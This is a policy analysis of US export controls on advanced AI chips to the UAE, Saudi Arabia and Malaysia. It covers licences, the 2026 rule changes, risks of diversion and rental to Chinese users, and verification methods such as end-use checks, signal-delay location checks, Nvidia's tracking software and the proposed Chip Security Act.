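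On the day of the authorisation, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times the number approved. Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain during the same visit by the Saudi crown prince to Washington. Almost a year later, in October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a programme to install around 27,000 chips, using up to 84 megawatts. The first phase was to begin in the last quarter of 2026 and the large deployments in mid-2027.

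| Deal | Chips promised or licensed | Known deliveries | Site operator | Permitted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | About 82,000 A100-equivalents | 21,500 A100-equivalents by November 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers |
| Abu Dhabi campus | Reportedly 500,000 a year for the whole UAE | No public count | G42 with US companies | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers |
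| G42 licence | Up to 35,000 GB300s | No public count | G42 | Not published |
| Humain licence | Up to 35,000 GB300s | No public count | Humain and its partners | Not published |

Humain's October programme allows about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At roughly the same rate, the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 64,000 chips, nearly twice what G42 could buy under its licence, and the full 5 gigawatts would hold about 1.6 million. G42 therefore needed either American companies to bring their own chips or a more generous arrangement with Washington, which it got in July 2026.

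### The July 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced that the UAE would move into Country Group A:5, which gives it easier access to some military goods, satellites and other sensitive items. The legal text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted a list of approved recipients.

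| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | Yes, unless BIS approves them |

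The rule does not limit how many chips approved recipients may buy. In less than eight months, G42 went from a licence for 35,000 chips to an open-ended approval. BIS can no longer attach new conditions each time G42 orders more, although any conditions from the earlier licence or the 2025 agreement may still bind the company.

The expiry date gives BIS some leverage back. G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The rule does not explain what this would involve. If G42 only moved its legal headquarters, US courts would have more power over it, but Sheikh Tahnoun could still control it. A change of ownership would be a much greater concession.

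An applicant for approval asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. This is quick for export licensing and leaves little time to examine a company's customers.

Exporters can also easily misread the exemption, because much of the UAE remains outside it. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* warns exporters to check whether a shipment needs a licence, and notes that G42 and Core42 are approved only for advanced computing items. The eight American companies may also receive the other sensitive goods that the new status makes available.

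### Licence requirements after November 2026

The July approvals do not override US end-use rules, including the November tenant rule. A supplier therefore needs a licence if it knows that a G42 data centre has large Chinese tenants, even though G42 is an approved recipient. G42 could reach the threshold by renting out about 200 GB300s, well under 1% of its original allowance.

The UAE's position under the country licences is less clear. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named the UAE in its licence requirement for the less powerful of the controlled chips. For the most powerful chips, it relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it said it would keep enforcing for the UAE. The November rule then abolished the worldwide requirement. But BIS described the licences for the five new countries as an addition to "current license requirements", which suggests that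 it meant to keep the UAE's terms. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main effects also includes no change for the UAE.

Saudi Arabia has had no comparable upgrade. It falls under the older licence requirements that the November rule restored, so Humain still needs licences. American cloud companies probably need them for Riyadh too, because their exemption covers only the five newly added countries.

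In January 2026, the UAE and Qatar also joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Membership shows political alignment but does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore was among the first members, and BIS still put it on the November list.

### War and the sites

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April, the Iranian armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its supposed location on a map. The Straits Times reports that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has also attacked.

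State-backed Emirati companies kept building the campus after taking steps to protect their staff, according to *Gulf data centre projects press ahead despite war risks* in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and said that its plan for more than 6 gigawatts was on schedule. The 84 megawatts it announced a month later would be about 1.4% of that.

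The war has changed the design of the Abu Dhabi project. Officials now expect to replace most of the single campus with a network of data centres around the country, while the first phase goes ahead at the original site. They are considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned and that it keeps the details under review.

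Spreading the chips across many sites makes sense as protection against missiles, but it weakens one of the main arguments for the deals, that the chips would be easy to inspect. An inspector could visit one campus in Abu Dhabi much more easily than a dozen sites, especially if some of them hold military data and admit few foreigners. Attacks could also make it harder to account for the chips. If a missile destroys a hall recorded as holding 5,000 chips, someone has to establish that all 5,000 were inside.

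### The case for the deals

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser when the deals were made, argued that fears of diversion were exaggerated because server racks are huge and heavy, and an inspector could visit a data centre and count them. This is a good response to fears of the kind of smuggling alleged in Singapore, but it does not address rental.

BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and keeps an export control officer there who works with the local authorities. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary on the July rule inaccurate. He says the UAE's higher export status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Both BIS and Core42 have an obvious interest in making these claims, and neither has published an audit that would support them.

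American involvement is a stronger argument because Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI would risk prosecution at home if they knowingly helped a banned customer, and they have far more to lose than a broker in Singapore. Western-owned firms in Turkey were similarly cautious over Russia.

The Gulf buyers also need years of further deliveries. Even when the first 200 megawatts are running, 96% of the planned Abu Dhabi capacity will still be without chips, and no other supplier could fill it. Sheikh Tahnoun would risk those deliveries by passing a few thousand chips to China. The deals therefore probably give the UAE a stronger incentive to prevent diversion now than they will when the campus is nearly full.

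Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Hancock in an interview that he expects the relationship to outlast Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia because agreements between governments support it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, expects Nvidia to honour its contracts and pay more attention to compliance and end-use checks.

### The case against them

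US leverage shrinks as the chips arrive. If the United States stopped deliveries after Stargate UAE was complete, the UAE would keep a gigawatt of computing power, or about 320,000 chips at the ratio of chips to power in Humain's programme. The Biden administration designed its Diffusion Rule with this risk in mind. The rule capped exports to the Gulf and kept the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest partner countries because, in CSIS's view, Saudi Arabia and the UAE remained outside Western intelligence-sharing networks.

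American operators reduce this risk because they could shut out users and withdraw their staff. But since July, the Emirati government and G42 have been able to buy chips without an American company on site.

State ownership makes enforcement harder. If G42 broke its promises, Emirati investigators would have to pursue a company controlled by their own national security adviser, a difficulty Malaysia's customs officers did not face when they seized servers from an unnamed syndicate. The armed forces are an even harder case, because they may now receive chips without a licence and have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

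John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor on the House committee, raised the old Chinese connections when the campus agreement was announced in May 2025 and wanted safeguards before any more deals went ahead. G42's divestment addresses part of this concern. But the UAE trades heavily with China and has been a hub for goods bound for Russia and Iran, so its government has long done business with all sides.

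*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the July rule and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its national security risks. It also reports that MGX, which BIS promised to treat favourably, used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated business for a $2 billion investment. This gives other governments a reason to doubt that BIS rewards countries for careful enforcement, although it does not prove that the investment influenced the rule.

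BIS's own explanation for the upgrade raises a similar doubt. BIS cited the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion, but also its help in the war with Iran, its defence partnership with the United States and its investments there. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the decision to the UAE's growing role in US strategy towards Iran. In the earlier model of a host government's choice, a reward encourages enforcement only if the host would lose it by failing to enforce. An ally that hosts American troops next to its data centres may reasonably expect the United States to forgive lapses in enforcement, as the UAE's earlier trade with Iran suggests.

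The upgrade also gave the UAE something new to lose, because under the November rule the United States could lower the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE could then lose easier access to military goods as well as chips. That penalty would be serious, but the threat is hard to believe while the United States needs the UAE's help against Iran.

There is little evidence for or against compliance. Epoch AI's count includes no Gulf cases, which is encouraging, but it stops at the end of 2025, and no public inspection records show what has happened since.

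### Who does the enforcing

Whether the Abu Dhabi campus weakens chip controls or helps enforce them depends on the kind of breach. If a Chinese laboratory tries to rent chips there through a company in another country, the American cloud provider holds the contract, sees the payments and can close the account. The Emirati government may never learn of the attempt. In the part of the campus that US companies operate, those companies enforce US rules, and the UAE's main contribution was to allow them to operate there.

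If someone tries to remove servers, the operator should notice that machines are missing, but Emirati police and customs officers would have to stop the shipment. Whether they would act against a well-connected local company is unknown, because no such case has become public.

G42's own data centres are the main test of whether the UAE will enforce the controls. Microsoft has a seat on G42's board and a contract it could take to arbitration, but a board member does not see every customer account, and the July rule does not require an American operator. The main safeguard is therefore the UAE government's interest in future deliveries, and the BIS officer in the country serves as a check. Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. Humain still has to apply for more licences, so BIS can examine how it has used its first 35,000 chips before approving any of the other 565,000 it says it wants.

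Some members of Congress want tighter rules for both countries' suppliers. After the Nvidia scandal, Moolenaar and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, pressed to make chip-control measures law, and lawmakers hoped to attach several bills to the annual defence act. Hancock reports that Gulf governments worry more about slower approvals from Washington than about Nvidia's change of leadership.

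The next fixed date is 6 April 2027, when the approvals of G42 and Core42 expire. If the companies apply to renew them, BIS will have a reason to ask for customer lists, chip inventories and site access. But BIS granted the current approvals without publishing an explanation, and it could renew them the same way.

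## Checking where chips are and who uses them

When BIS renews G42's approval or licenses an operator in Johor, it needs to know whether the chips are still in place and who is using them. Officers can visit a site, and the chips can send signals that reveal roughly where they are. BIS depends mostly on the operator's records to find out who is renting the chips.

### End-use checks

BIS conducts end-use checks before and after a sale, according to the OIG, the Commerce Department's internal watchdog. In a pre-license check, officials look into the buyer before BIS decides on the application. For a server order, they might check whether the buyer has a building with enough power and cooling. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits after delivery, asks to see the machines, compares their serial numbers with the invoices and questions the managers.

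An inspector on an announced visit sees only the outside of whatever machines the operator presents that day, so looking at them is not enough, as the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case illustrate. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) argues for random or very short-notice inspections, like those at nuclear sites. BIS would find these hard to arrange abroad.

American officers have no police powers in Malaysia or the UAE, so they need a company's consent and at least the host government's tolerance to visit it. Singapore has promised to help with US checks, but China's commerce ministry has often delayed them. Since October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying US goods harder. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List.

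The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists eleven export control officer posts abroad, including one in Singapore and one in Dubai. The officers cover regions, so the one in Singapore has the large task of dealing with neighbouring countries too. The *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* describes the Super Micro servers as "routed through intermediaries in Southeast Asia", which suggests that the unnamed main buyer was also there.

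BIS made more than a thousand end-use checks a year worldwide in the early 2020s, covering all kinds of controlled goods. If eleven officers shared a thousand checks, each would do fewer than two a week, and agents sent from the United States do some of them. At two visits a week, an officer who did nothing else would need about six months to visit each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centres once.

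The Trump administration asked Congress for $303 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in fiscal 2026. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that this would have raised the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) would have nearly tripled the enforcement budget, from about $55 million in 2024 to $158 million.

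Congress approved much less. The House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary* gives the increase as $44 million, and Torres Trade Law puts the new total at $235 million. BIS's budget therefore rose 23%, about two-fifths of the increase it wanted. BIS reported a major expansion of its enforcement staff in 2026. For fiscal 2027 it requested $450 million, including money for 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*.

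### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip's reply to a message can show that it is within a certain distance of the sender. The check works like this:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.

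Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, 30 km away. The distance alone accounts for 0.3 milliseconds, but cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so the reply takes 2 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 200 km of Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

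| Round trip | Maximum distance from Singapore | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is in or near Johor, and not in China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip could be elsewhere in Malaysia or in Indonesia, but not in southern China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | The chip could be in southern China, or in Johor on a slow connection |

A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one, because someone in Shenzhen can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The server should therefore repeat the test and use the fastest result. Radio links can carry signals at up to 300 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Even at that speed, a 2-millisecond reply places the chip within 300 km of the server.

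Johor is far enough from China to leave plenty of room for error. If the chip took 5 milliseconds to sign the random number, the total response time of 7 milliseconds would still rule out Shenzhen. Checking a chip's location is harder in northern Vietnam, because Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. A landmark server in Hanoi would need a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip had not crossed the border.

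Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

Delay-based location checks need landmark servers near the declared sites, a network connection to the chips, keys that nobody can copy out of the chips, and a reliable list of where each chip should be. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100s. This shows that the chips can respond, but not that the system would withstand a determined attack across hundreds of thousands of them. Voltgrid also relays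 a warning that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

A chip in a Chinese laboratory need not respond to a location check, so the warning sign would often be no response from a chip that is supposed to be in Johor. But chips also stop responding when they break, sit in storage or lose their connection. A former BIS agent quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) expected many false positives and preferred to spend the money on end-use checks and better tracing of sales.

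The number of false alarms could be a problem. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed to respond in a given month, BIS would have 1,000 missing replies to explain, about as many as the end-use checks it used to make in a year. Many would come from the same few sites, though, and operators could resolve most of them with repair records. The two methods also work well together, since a single officer in Singapore can use missing replies to decide which data centres to visit first.

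### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Data-centre operators can use it for free to see where their GPUs are, monitor their condition and verify cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

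On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States. These are cloud companies that mainly buy GPUs and rent them out. The tool lets them prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. By then it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs worldwide, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

Voltgrid notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which chips the requirement covers or what happens to operators that refuse. Attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report about itself, works only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, not on the H100s and H200s that made up most of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2024.

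The requirement is also aimed at cloud companies, but some of the alleged diversions went through firms that may never have run a data centre. Such a firm could take delivery of servers and never install the software. Nvidia would notice only if it checked whether every server it supplied had been switched on and had reported from the right place.

Operators have a commercial reason to cooperate. International Computer Concepts, a US server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. BIS could strengthen that incentive by making tracked chips easier to license.

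### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reproduced by Senator Banks's office, reported that by July the act was likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, along with two other chip bills.

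On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the plan for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. At a Senate hearing the same day, Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated as chief executive in late November, acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. The act had not become law by 5 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

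The details may still change. The version by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated 28 June, lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another that the department considers reliable;
- location checks by signal delay;
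- any other method that gives the department significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

The department could vary the checks it requires by region and company. For example, Microsoft might only have to certify its inventory in Abu Dhabi, while a new operator in Johor might have to run location checks.

The department would have one year to put the requirement into effect. Rehman points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days. If the act became law on 31 December 2026, a report to Congress would be due in late July 2027 and proposed rules in late September. The requirement would apply when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred, so it largely wouldn't cover chips already installed abroad until they changed hands or were put to a different use.

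The June text could benefit host countries, because the report to Congress must include any recommendations for more flexible export controls on chips with security mechanisms. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the act, argues that without location checks BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that increase demand for Chinese chips and freer exports that allow more diversion. A country like Malaysia cannot yet count on gaining anything from good compliance, but it would gain if location checks led to easier licensing.

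The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman wants this to be compulsory. A shared record would help Malaysia, which had to ask the United States who was importing Nvidia chips, but the text does not require the department to share it with host governments.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushed security features could reduce trust in American chips (SIA (2026)). But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia representatives told him the mandates were feasible. Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia's decision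 to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is better evidence that basic location checks are practical.

The June text addresses some of the industry's objections, since it does not require physical changes to chips and lets companies use audits instead. Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* that the bill had benefited from industry feedback.

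The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues instead that the checks could open chips to attack. It compares the checks with the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in that chip in 1994. The comparison is a fair warning about rushed designs, but a location check needs only a signed reply, not access to a customer's data. Under the June text, the act also does not direct the department to require "kill switches", which disable chips remotely, or anything that meaningfully weakens the chips' security.

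In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, citing US lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese companies that buy Nvidia's chips legally have an understandable reason to avoid hardware that reports to an American server. A data centre in Johor has less reason to object if it has already accepted US conditions, although its Chinese tenants may want to know what the software records.

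### Identifying tenants

Location checks cannot show who is renting a chip. To find out, an operator has to identify its customers, as a bank does before opening an account. It can ask for company records, the names of the ultimate owners and the location of the headquarters, then check the answers against the bank account used for payment and where users log in from.

The operator usually knows much more about the machines than about the tenant's owners. It can see how many chips the tenant has rented, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Training a large model tends to keep many chips busy and constantly exchanging data for weeks, while the load from a service that answers users' questions rises and falls over the day. The operator can use these patterns to detect a tenant that has lied about its work, but not to identify who owns it.

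Intermediaries can hide who is using the chips without any forged documents. For example, an operator in Johor might rent 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which then rents 1,000 of them to a company in Japan whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing. Each contract names a real company, but the operator's records list only the Singaporean reseller, although the Chinese-owned company has passed the November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s.

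To find out who uses its chips, the operator needs the reseller to name its customers and prove who owns them. It can write that duty into the contract, ban further subletting and reserve the right to inspect the reseller's records. A shell company may ignore these terms, as it could ignore the EU's ban on re-export to Russia. But the operator can cut off access the same day, a remedy that an exporter of machine tools lacks.

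*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report in The Information that Nvidia now also requires neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If a Chinese developer splits its use among ten operators to stay below the threshold at each one, no single operator can see the total, but Nvidia could add it up from the lists. The developer could still hide the total by using a different company name at each operator, and a list made before delivery would miss tenants who arrive later.

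Host governments can help connect those names because they keep company registers and can demand ownership records. Malaysia could do this by adding tenants to its proposed disclosure law.

Customer checks also take time and money. The sales chief of International Computer Concepts told Martin that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

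### Matching the checks to the routes

| Check | Diverted chip | Undeclared tenant | Use split among operators | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | Yes, if the officer can verify the actual chips | Only if the officer also sees customer records | No | Host government and operator |
| Location check by delay | Yes, if the chip has left the country | No | No | Chip maker, with the operator keeping chips connected |
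| Operator's inventory statement | Yes, if the operator is honest | No | No | Operator |
| Customer identification | No | Yes, if intermediaries name their customers | No | Operator, with help from the host's company records |
| Comparing customer lists | No | Sometimes | Yes, if the names can be linked | Operators, and the chip maker or BIS |

The checks become more useful when someone compares their results. Suppose Nvidia's records show that an operator in Johor received 2,000 chips. A location check gets replies from 1,980 of them, and the operator's customer list accounts for 1,500. An officer should ask to see the 20 chips that didn't reply, which may be broken or may have left the country. Another 480 chips replied from near Johor but have no listed user. They may be idle, which the operator can show from its power and usage records, or an undeclared tenant may be using them.
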